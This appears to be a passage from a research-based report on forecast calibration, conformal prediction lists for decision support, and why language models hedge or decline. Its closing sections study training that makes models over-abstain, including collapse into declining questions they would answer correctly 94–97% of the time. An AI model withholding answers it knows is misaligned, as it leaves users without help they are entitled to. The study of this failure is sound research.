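A better Brier score does not lead directly to more money or better health. Suppose the tool is too cautious by the √3 formula on all its cases, so that it reports 85% on the 600 easy ones and 53% on the 100 hard ones. Its Brier score, which compares its confidence with whether each answer was right, is 0.111, compared with 0.101 for the calibrated version. Nearly two thirds of that difference comes from the easy cases, where 85% is still above the threshold, so the excess caution changes no decision.

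### Canadian intelligence analysts

Some of the clearest evidence of underconfidence comes from studies of people. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. The forecasts were made by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. The analysts chose each probability from nine values ranging from 0 to 10 out of 10, and these numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Two experts from outside the division then determined what had happened.

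The analysts were accurate, with probabilities on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and a Brier score of 0.074. But their probabilities were on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%, and the calibration curves had the S shape of underconfidence.

Mandel and Barnes tried values of *a* from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. With that correction, the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Since a formula of this kind changes only calibration, these figures imply that the Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060. The analysts' scale did not allow values such as 87%, so Mandel and Barnes also tested a version that moved each forecast to the nearest permitted value, so that 6 out of 10 became 7.5, and 7.5 became 9. This version worked almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points, but it also turned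 every 9 out of 10 into a certainty, which few analysts would be willing to endorse.

These gains are somewhat overstated, because a was fitted to the same 1,514 forecasts used to measure the improvement. The bias is probably small, since a was the only number fitted. A larger limitation is that the study could use only forecasts with clear outcomes and numerical probabilities. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. These are arguably the most cautious forecasts, but they can't be placed on a calibration plot.

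Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were too cautious because they were held accountable. The analysts had to defend their judgements to managers and to sceptical readers in government, and they knew the consequences of being wrong. The political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who were overconfident, knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. The Canadian data fit this explanation, since underconfidence was greater on questions that mattered more to policy and greater on hard questions than on easy ones. The difference between hard and easy questions is the reverse of the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found in language models, so easy questions cannot explain the analysts' caution.

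Still, nobody varied the analysts' accountability, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply playing it safe. Review by managers and peers may have contributed in another way, because a compromise between two forecasts is always less extreme than the bolder one.

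Mandel and Barnes also argue that in intelligence work overconfidence will usually do more harm than underconfidence, and that underconfident analysts at least have good judgement, even if they understate it. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. Readers may also have learned to adjust for a cautious source by reading "likely" as "almost certain". If the agency starts correcting its forecasts without telling them, they will correct a second time and end up overconfident.

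### Language models that pull towards 50%

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fault in language models. It describes a forecasting system built at an AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news independently, and each produces a forecast. A supervising model looks for disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. A fixed correction with a = √3 then moves the resulting probability further from 50%.

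The team tested the correction on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public set of yes-or-no questions about future events. It lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about 6%. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The formula hardly moves forecasts near 50%, and forecasts near 0% or 100% have little error left to remove. The value √3 came from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts, so the gain does not come from fitting the formula to these questions.

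When Alur and colleagues instead fitted the correction on an older set of forecasting questions, the score improved only to 0.1104, just over half the earlier gain. The amount of underconfidence evidently differed between the two sets, even though both contained general questions about world events.

They also report that simple prompt changes did little to reduce hedging and that the mathematical correction was more reliable. They give no figures and do not list the prompts, so this is weak evidence about prompting in general. It is consistent with the idea that a model can follow an instruction to be bolder without adjusting by the right amount, which a formula fitted to outcomes provides.

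The two worked examples of hedging are less convincing than the scores. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month, and it rose. But the model had found that the index rises in about 61% of months, so 60% may have been the right forecast. In the other, the model forecast whether a swimmer's 14-year-old world record would survive another month. It estimated a chance above 99% that the record would survive any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknowns. This hedging was deliberate, but a one-point change has almost no effect on the Brier score.

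The underconfidence may not come entirely from the model. Alur and colleagues applied the correction to combined forecasts, and combining can itself pull a forecast towards 50%. Suppose a model finds one strong piece of evidence in half its runs and forecasts 95%, but misses it in the other half and forecasts 65%. The average is 80%, although anyone who had seen all the evidence would probably give a higher probability. Human forecasts show the same effect. For a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, the best value of a for the combined forecasts was 1.72, almost exactly √3.

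### A forecast that contradicts its own arithmetic

In May 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch published *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, for which expert human forecasters audited the 130 worst forecasts that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had made on the company's benchmark. One question, asked in October 2025, was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters as primaries. It multiplied the two and got 1.34 million, which is above the threshold. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance, but more than 2 million people voted.

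There was some reason to doubt the agent's estimate, which exceeded the threshold by only 3%. A ratio from past elections can easily be off by more than that. But this doubt justified lowering the forecast only to near 50%. A forecast of 25% implies that the outcome was unlikely, which contradicts the agent's own estimate.

Stretching a forecast of 25% with a = √3 gives 13%, which is further from the truth. The correction helps only when a forecast is on the correct side of 50% but too close to it. A forecast that the model's reasoning has moved to the wrong side needs a different correction. An operator can catch some of these cases by comparing the reasoning with the final number and investigating why they disagree.

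In another example the agent erred towards "yes", giving an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% by the end of the year, when it lost about 5%. But in two more, the agent seems to have leaned towards "no" rather than towards 50%. It gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, after describing the route by which the council later adopted one. It also gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact between their governments, which happened within weeks. FutureSearch compares this to an old forecasters' adage, "things don't happen". An 8% forecast of change is also a 92% forecast of no change, so it would count as overconfidence on a calibration plot if such events often happened.

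The audit cannot show whether they did. If a calibrated forecaster gives 8% to a hundred events, about eight of them will happen, and those eight will be among its worst forecasts. Because the auditors selected the worst forecasts, they were bound to find cases like these. The New York forecast is still informative because its flaw is visible in the reasoning, whatever the outcome. But the audit doesn't measure how common that flaw is, and FutureSearch itself calls the examples rare.

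### When the same correction does harm

Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested the √3 correction again in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026), using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. This time the correction made the forecasts slightly less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

A correction that is too strong can easily worsen the score of a mildly underconfident tool. For example, the formula raises 70% forecasts to 81%. If the events happen 81% of the time, the expected Brier score for those forecasts improves from 0.166 to 0.154. If they happen 70% of the time, it worsens from 0.210 to 0.222. The break-even point is halfway between the two forecasts, at about 76%, so the correction worsens the score if the events happen less often than that, even if they happen more than 70% of the time.

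The two tests used different models and questions, among other differences, and neither shows which difference mattered. Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts instead of combined ones, so their forecasts lacked whatever caution averaging adds. Averaging ten runs without any correction improved their score to 0.1417. They also told the model in the prompt that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. Stretching the forecasts did not help, even though such a warning might be expected to make them too cautious.

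In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (July 2026), Li, Tao and colleagues gave panels of three GPT-5.4-mini agents a fixed set of documents about each question and had them discuss it over two rounds. The questions came from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and only 23% of them resolved as "yes". The agents were overconfident on the "yes" side, so Li and colleagues moved forecasts above 30% half of the way down to 30%, and those below 30% a fifth of the way up to it.

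The two corrections treat the same forecast very differently:

| Stated probability | Stretched with a = √3 | Pulled towards 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 14% |
| 30% | 19% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 81% | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 60% |

Pulling forecasts towards 30% improved the Brier score from 0.1647 to 0.1575 on the 250 questions that Li and colleagues had used to choose the settings. The same settings improved the score from 0.2212 to 0.2006 on 231 questions from another benchmark, which is more convincing. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the bias comes from the model rather than the questions, because most answers in both sets were "no", and pulling forecasts towards 30% is likely to help wherever that is true. It would probably have made forecasts worse on the cancer trials, three quarters of which were completed.

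Li and colleagues also tested a baseline that gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes. It scored 0.1782 on the first set and 0.2290 on the second. None of the nine rival methods they tested, including their own version of the AIA Forecaster, beat it on either set. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows the exact share of "yes" outcomes in advance. But a method that does worse than a constant probability has problems that calibration alone may not fix.

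### Different models, different errors

The direction of error can differ between models on the same task. In the cancer-trial study, DeepSeek answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than a constant forecast. Platt scaling improved its score to 0.148 by moving its forecasts away from those extremes. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130 without correction. Applying the same correction to all four models would have been wrong for at least one of them.

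In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested Platt scaling on a single forecasting system running different models. It gave small gains with Kimi K2.5 but no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains with Kimi were smaller when the system could see the betting odds, probably because the odds had already moved its forecasts towards sensible values.

Newer models also err in different directions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to design small experiments and state the chance that each would pass a test the model had set for it. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models overestimated how often their experiments would pass, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. However, the models were judging different experiments, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set themselves stricter tests.

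Those averages also show that probabilities can be too high without being overconfident. Only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's experiments passed. A model that gives a 30% chance to events that happen 20% of the time overestimates how often they happen, but its probabilities are also too close to 50%. Extremising would lower them and bring them closer to the actual rate.

Other recent tests found clear overconfidence. *OWE-Bench* (2026) had models read the logs of their own long engineering tasks and predict their scores on hidden tests. Each model's predictions were too high by an average of 13 to 40 percentage points. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that every model it tested was overconfident when forecasting the dates of scientific developments or answering yes-or-no questions about them, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5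 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. These two studies alone would suggest making every forecast less extreme, the opposite of the correction suggested by the AIA Forecaster alone.

### Fitting a correction to one system

The owner of a decision aid therefore has to measure the tool's own errors, on the kind of case it will face. The work is modest:

1. Save the tool's stated probabilities, including those for cases on which it abstained, and record the outcomes.
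2. Draw the calibration plot to see whether the forecasts are too timid, too bold or shifted to one side.
3. Fit a and b on the older cases.
4. Compare the Brier score with and without the correction on newer cases that played no part in the fitting.
5. Keep the correction only if it helps there, and repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the number of runs changes.

Saving the abstained cases matters because they are the ones an underconfident tool wrongly withholds. In the thousand-case example, a plot of only the answered cases would omit the 69% group, leaving a gap between 53% and 85%.

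Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% must be handled separately, because their logits are infinite and no finite value of a can move them. The usual remedy is to replace them with values such as 1% and 99% before fitting. The choice of these values matters for a tool like DeepSeek in the cancer-trial study, where most of the forecasts were at the two ends of the scale.

The Brier score can also understate how much errors at the top of the scale matter. Suppose a mistake by the tool counts as a loss of 10 and one by the reviewer as a loss of 1, and the tool should therefore answer only above 97%. The √3 correction turns 90% into 98%, so the tool now answers every case it had put at 90%. If those answers are right 93% of the time, the expected loss is 0.70 per case, compared with 0.30 if the tool defers. Yet stating 98% instead of 93% adds only 0.0025 per case to the Brier score, too little to notice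 in an overall average. An owner with a high threshold should therefore check the corrected probabilities just above it against outcomes, even when the correction has improved the overall score.

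## Ranges and lists of possibilities too wide to act on

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless. A tool may give a 99% chance that a patient will leave hospital within the next year, but a ward manager cannot plan beds around that. Lists of possible answers have the same weakness. A tool that recognises seven skin conditions and lists all seven for every photograph will always include the right one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a tool can trivially meet any guarantee of including the right answer by returning every possible answer.

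The *hit rate* is the share of lists or ranges that contain the truth. (Statisticians usually call this coverage, but coverage here means the share of cases a tool answers.) A tool that always names all seven conditions answers every case and has a hit rate of 100%, but the nurse learns no more from it than if it had abstained.

### How conformal prediction builds a list

Conformal prediction is a method for turning any model's output into lists or ranges with a chosen hit rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes an explosion of interest over the last ten years or so. The common version works like this:

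1. Collect past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each case by how badly the model did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label.
3. Choose a hit rate, such as 90%, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, work out the score each label would have if it were the right one. List every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

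If a clinic has 99 past photographs, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the tool lists every condition to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives a lesion a 60% chance of being a harmless mole, 22% melanoma, 16% a wart and 2% anything else, the list has three entries. For an easy photograph, where the model gives one condition 97%, the list has one entry.

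If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the right label. This holds even for a poor model, which reaches the same hit rate with longer lists.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over many cases. Lists for easy photographs might include the right condition 97% of the time and lists for hard ones 70%, so a nurse looking at a three-condition list cannot assume a 90% chance that it includes the right one. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers nonetheless occasionally describe the guarantee as "personalized."

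The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases the clinic might have drawn. With 99 past cases, the clinic's actual hit rate will usually fall between 83% and 95%, and with 999, between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee, which holds in theory for any sample size, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases. With eight cases or fewer, the tool has to list every label, because the formula requires a score that doesn't exist (with eight cases, the ninth lowest).

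The guarantee can fail when new cases differ from the old ones. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes a skin-lesion tool set for a 90% hit rate. On new pictures from the original source, the tool achieved 90.4% with an average of 1.56 labels per list. On pictures from a different collection, the hit rate fell to 84.2% even though the average list grew to 1.89 labels, so users can't assume that a longer list is more reliable.

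### Why lists grow

The most obvious cause of overly long lists is a weak model. *MRC-Net*, which classifies plant diseases from photographs, aimed for lists that included the correct label 90% of the time on three sets of pictures. On two of them, the lists averaged about one label. On the third, where the model's single best answer was right only 39% of the time, they averaged 2.68 labels, and 29% had a single entry. The hit rate was close to 90% on all three sets, so a reader could not tell from it alone where the model was weak.

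A stricter guarantee also lengthens lists. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes the method as hedging "by offering more options" when the user demands more confidence. For the clinic with 99 photographs, raising the guarantee to 99% moves the cut-off from the 90th lowest score to the 99th. If that score is 0.99, the list includes every condition with a probability of 1% or more.

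Catching the last few cases of a rare disease can require adding many labels to the lists of possible diagnoses. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) tested tools that choose among Parkinson's disease, a rarer group of similar disorders called atypical parkinsonism, and neither. The test used 10,302 records from 3,434 people, counting each person three times. One conformal policy listed atypical parkinsonism in 503 of the 513 records where it was correct, and its lists averaged 1.85 labels. Another policy caught the remaining ten, but its lists averaged 2.29 of the three possible labels, which comes to about 4,600 extra labels in total. Whether ten more correct listings justify the longer lists depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is and what the doctor does with a list that rules out little.

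Lists and ranges also grow when the score is bad at separating plausible answers from implausible ones. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) compared ways of combining three scores to predict numerical quantities. On one dataset, two methods both had hit rates of about 92%, but their prediction sets had average sizes of 13.4 and 22.4. On the other two datasets, the better method's sets were only 6% or 7% smaller, so a better score does not always help much. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with the labels that several experts gave to the same images of cervical cells. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

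### Scoring a range

A measure that counts only hits rewards wide ranges, and one that counts only width rewards narrow ones. The interval score combines the two. For a range from l to u that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the range missed)

The distance is zero if the true value is inside the range, and a lower score is better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score.

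Suppose the true value is 62. The range 40 to 60 has a width of 20 and missed by 2, so it scores 20 + 40 = 60. The range 10 to 90 contains the true value but scores 80 for its width. The narrow range has the better (lower) score even though it missed. If the true value were 63, the two ranges would tie, and at 70 the narrow one would score 220 against 80 for the wide one.

Because of the factor 2/α, an honest range gets the best expected score. Raising the upper end of a 90% range by one unit adds 1 to the width and cuts the penalty by 20 whenever the true value lies above the range, so it improves the expected score only while the chance of such a value exceeds 5%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves out 5% on each side and contains the true value 90% of the time.

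Like calibration, the interval score means little for a single case. A tool whose ranges are 20 wide and miss by 2 one time in ten has an average score of 24. If the ranges miss by 10 half the time, the average is 120, which is worse than the 80 scored by a tool whose ranges are 80 wide and never miss.

The width of a range is still only a rough guide to whether someone can act on it. A hospital that moves patients to another ward if they will stay more than 30 days can act on a forecast of 40 to 90 days but not on one of 28 to 32.

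### What people want from an estimate

People often prefer a narrow estimate that is slightly wrong to a wide one that is right. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates by preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the comparisons. Participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the answer was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the narrow estimate.

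The interval score at 90% supports their preference for the narrow estimate, which scores 190 against 250 for the wide one (lower is better). At 95%, each unit by which a range misses the true value adds 40 instead of 20, so the narrow estimate scores 370 and the wide one wins. The preference is therefore reasonable for someone who can tolerate an occasional miss, but not for someone who needs a range that is almost never wrong.

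Yaniv and Foster explain the rankings as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy by dividing the distance between the range's midpoint and the true value by the range's width. The narrow estimate's midpoint was off by 14 and its width was 10, giving a ratio of 1.4, compared with 0.06 for the wide estimate. Widening a range lowers this ratio, so it counts as more accurate, but also makes the estimate less informative. In their model, people add the two together.

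The same trade-off appears when people produce estimates. In the 1997 work, 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. The ranges contained the truth only 43% of the time, and the median participant would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest that listeners reward informative estimates immediately but discover errors only later. That pressure leads forecasters to give ranges that are too narrow, whereas a conformal tool with a strict target and a weak model gives ranges that are too wide.

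These were quiz questions, and nobody had to act on the answers, so the results show that people dislike wide ranges, not that narrow ranges lead to better decisions. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that when people knew too little to be both confident and informative, they often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified. If "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid choosing between confidence and informativeness, but a tool that must always give a range doesn't have that option.

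### Experiments with lists

Short lists whose length varies with the difficulty of the case can help people decide. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Participants were also randomly assigned to receive no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal list that contained the correct label about as often as those three did. The conformal lists averaged 1.68, 2.49 and 1.82 labels on the three tasks.

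On every task, people with conformal lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists of three. On the emotion task, for example, they classified 59.1% of comments correctly, compared with 55.4%. But the model's top answer was right for 67.2% of those comments. People with conformal lists also did worse than the model alone at classifying names, and did better than it only on the photographs.

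Cresswell and colleagues then gave 50 new people longer lists for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 labels with the same target hit rate. Accuracy fell by two percentage points, to 56.9%. Fewer of the longer lists had a single label, and people do best with single-label lists. Lists from a weaker image model also helped less. Cresswell and colleagues did not test these follow-up results for statistical significance, and with groups of 50, the drop in accuracy could be chance.

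Much longer lists have mixed effects. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Some had no AI help, while others saw the model's best answer, its ten best answers or a conformal list. On hard but undistorted images, people with conformal lists were right 74.2% of the time when the lists averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged 51.5. However, the shorter and longer lists were for different images, and harder images get longer lists, so length may not have caused the whole drop.

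The results for hard images that the researchers had blurred or otherwise distorted are more surprising:

| What participants saw | Accuracy on images with lists averaging 30 labels | Accuracy on images with lists averaging 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| The model's best answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| The model's ten best answers | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 45.1% | 51.1% |

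A list of 30 labels almost doubled people's accuracy on images they could seldom identify by themselves. A list of 91 labels did not improve their accuracy on images they could identify about half the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstaining, by withholding the model's predictions, might be better in cases like these. Each result is based on only ten images, so a few unusual pictures could have shifted the figures. On easy distorted images, people were less accurate with conformal lists (79.5%) than with the single best answer (89.6%), although both always included the right label.

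*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two simplified users who help explain why a list's length matters more to some people than to others. An expert who recognises the right label whenever it appears is right as often as the list contains it (the hit rate), however long the list is. Someone who picks from the list at random is right with probability equal to the hit rate divided by the number of labels. The 91-label lists contained the right answer for nine of the ten images, so the expert would score 90% and the guesser about 1%. Zhang's participants scored 51%, recognising many of the right answers on the lists but missing many others.

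The best evidence on how a list's length affects accuracy comes from *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), because people in the study saw the same images with different lists. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 noisy images with 16 possible labels, using every list that its conformal method could produce for each image. People were more accurate with shorter lists as long as the list contained the right answer, except on very easy images. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8% of the time.

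In one version of the study, participants had to choose from the list. In another, they could also pick "Other" and give a label that was not on it. Participants were more accurate in the strict version, even though it guaranteed an error whenever the right label was missing. Presumably, people who had the "Other" option lost more accuracy by rejecting lists that contained the right label, a form of disuse, than they gained by rejecting lists that did not. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also look for the target hit rate at which people make the fewest errors, instead of fixing it at 90% or 95% in advance.

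*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) points out that people forced to choose from a list may fail where they would have been right alone, because the right answer is not on the list. It finds a trade-off between average accuracy and how often this happens.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to a series of linked decisions, in a trial where 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players whose options an AI had narrowed did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI playing alone. The AI alone was already far better than unaided players, so most of the 30% probably reflects the AI's skill, and the 2% is the better measure of what people added.

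In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), participants made better and faster decisions when the AI left them one option than when it left two, four or six, but they felt less autonomous. Accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six options, so cutting a list from six options to two may do little to improve accuracy.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that lists usually raised accuracy, but more for some groups than others, and that giving every group the same hit rate widened these gaps. A likely reason is that groups the model handles badly need longer lists to reach the same hit rate, and longer lists help people less.

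### Shortening a list safely

A short list or narrow range can be more dangerous than a long one because it can look decisive while leaving out the correct answer. That is a good reason not to shorten lists by simply deleting entries. In the Parkinson's study, a tool that returned only one label named the rare disorder in 53 of the 513 records where that was the correct diagnosis, while the conformal lists included it in 503. The overall hit rate fell only from 93.4% to 89.3%, so a manager who looked at the average could easily have missed how often the single-label tool failed to name the rare disorder.

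Better information can shorten a list while keeping the guarantee. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* predicted whether patients with advanced lung cancer would respond to treatment. Models that combined several sources, including scans and immune measurements, gave more decisive lists than models that used only one. When a list still contained both "will respond" and "will not respond", the study recommended monitoring the patient more closely or running more tests rather than changing the treatment.

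A better score can help when no further information is available. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that balances a short average list length against more single-label lists, while keeping the target hit rate. This fits Cresswell's finding that people gain most from single-label lists, but the paper tested the method on image and question-answering datasets, not with people making decisions.

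The tool can also show how likely each entry is. Hullman and colleagues observe that a prediction set does not measure how credible its items are. A nurse who sees only "harmless mole, melanoma, wart" gets the same list whether the model gives melanoma 16% or 60%. If the probabilities are well calibrated, printing them beside the labels gives the nurse a reason to act, even though the list still has three entries.

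## Why language models hedge and decline when they know the answer

A language model learns when to answer, hedge or decline largely from how its developers score its replies during training. Most scoring rewards guessing, and developers who correct for this by penalising errors, or by training the model on examples of "I don't know", can produce a model that withholds answers it would have got right.

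### The threshold hidden in a score

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule expressed in points. Answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9.

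Many tests of language models count only right answers, which sets λ to 0 and the threshold to 0%, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong grading the best reply is never an abstention, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

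OpenAI illustrates the effect with test results from the GPT-5 system card. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Its wrong answers were 49 percentage points lower, while its right answers were only 2 points lower. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the newer model still scores below zero, so by that standard it abstains too little.

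Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers does not seem to be enough to make it abstain when it should. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, up to 100, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, they should have answered only when they were more than 99% sure.

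### What a penalty buys in training

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard mathematics problems, using a different λ for each copy. The last two columns below show the score per 100 problems for two users, one who loses 1 point per error and one who loses 10.

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
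|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Raising the error penalty λ from 0 to 1 avoided about five wrong answers for each right one lost, but raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each wrong one avoided. Judging by the λ = 1 copy, about 88% of the extra answers the λ = 10 copy withheld would have been right. That is just under the 91% threshold for answering when λ = 10, so the training worked roughly as intended. For a user who loses 1 point per error, though, the λ = 10 copy is worse than the one that always answers. A model can over-abstain because its developer assumed errors were more harmful than they are for the person using it.

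*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But any fixed reward level suits only some users, and it would be better to let each user state the accuracy they need.

Attempts to train one model to adjust how often it abstains to the penalty for errors had failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a common training method called GRPO. GRPO has the model write several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose two of four replies abstain and two are wrong. The adjusted rewards are +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering wrongly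 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, because the division removes the difference. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the size of the penalty rarely affected what the model learned.

Without the division, and with some changes to keep training stable, a single model did respond to the stated target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is a real improvement, but 81% is well short of 90%, so the model still answered too often even though it declined almost half the questions.

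### When a model stops answering

A heavy penalty can also make a model stop answering altogether. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this when they trained a smaller model on logic puzzles. With the penalty λ set to 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. With λ = 10, its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell to 10%, but it kept declining nearly all the hard ones.

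*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can get stuck abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ = 9 points. The model is right on 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Answering an easy question then earns 0.5 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 7, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But training partly adjusts the model's general tendency to answer, which affects every question. Lowering that tendency immediately raises the average score, so the model becomes less likely to answer easy questions as well as hard ones.

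Once the model has almost stopped answering, it has few answers to learn from. If P is the probability of answering, the size of each correction is proportional to P(1 − P). At P = 0.001, corrections are about 1/250 of their size at P = 0.5. Developers usually also train the model to stay close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor, so it can't be relied on to prevent the collapse.

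In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and short factual questions, the model's median probability of answering 500 questions it could answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control version that differed only in having no reward signal from the hard questions. A developer who watched only the average reward would have missed the problem, because a model that stops answering also stops losing points, so its reward rises towards zero.

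The collapse can be temporary. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering by step 10, hardly answered for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions it could answer. The collapse also isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues tested one family of models and deliberately mixed the questions so that answering all of them would lose points. Other training data may not meet that condition, particularly when the penalty is low. Even so, *KARL* (2026) reports excessive early abstention and irreversible collapse with a penalty of only 1.

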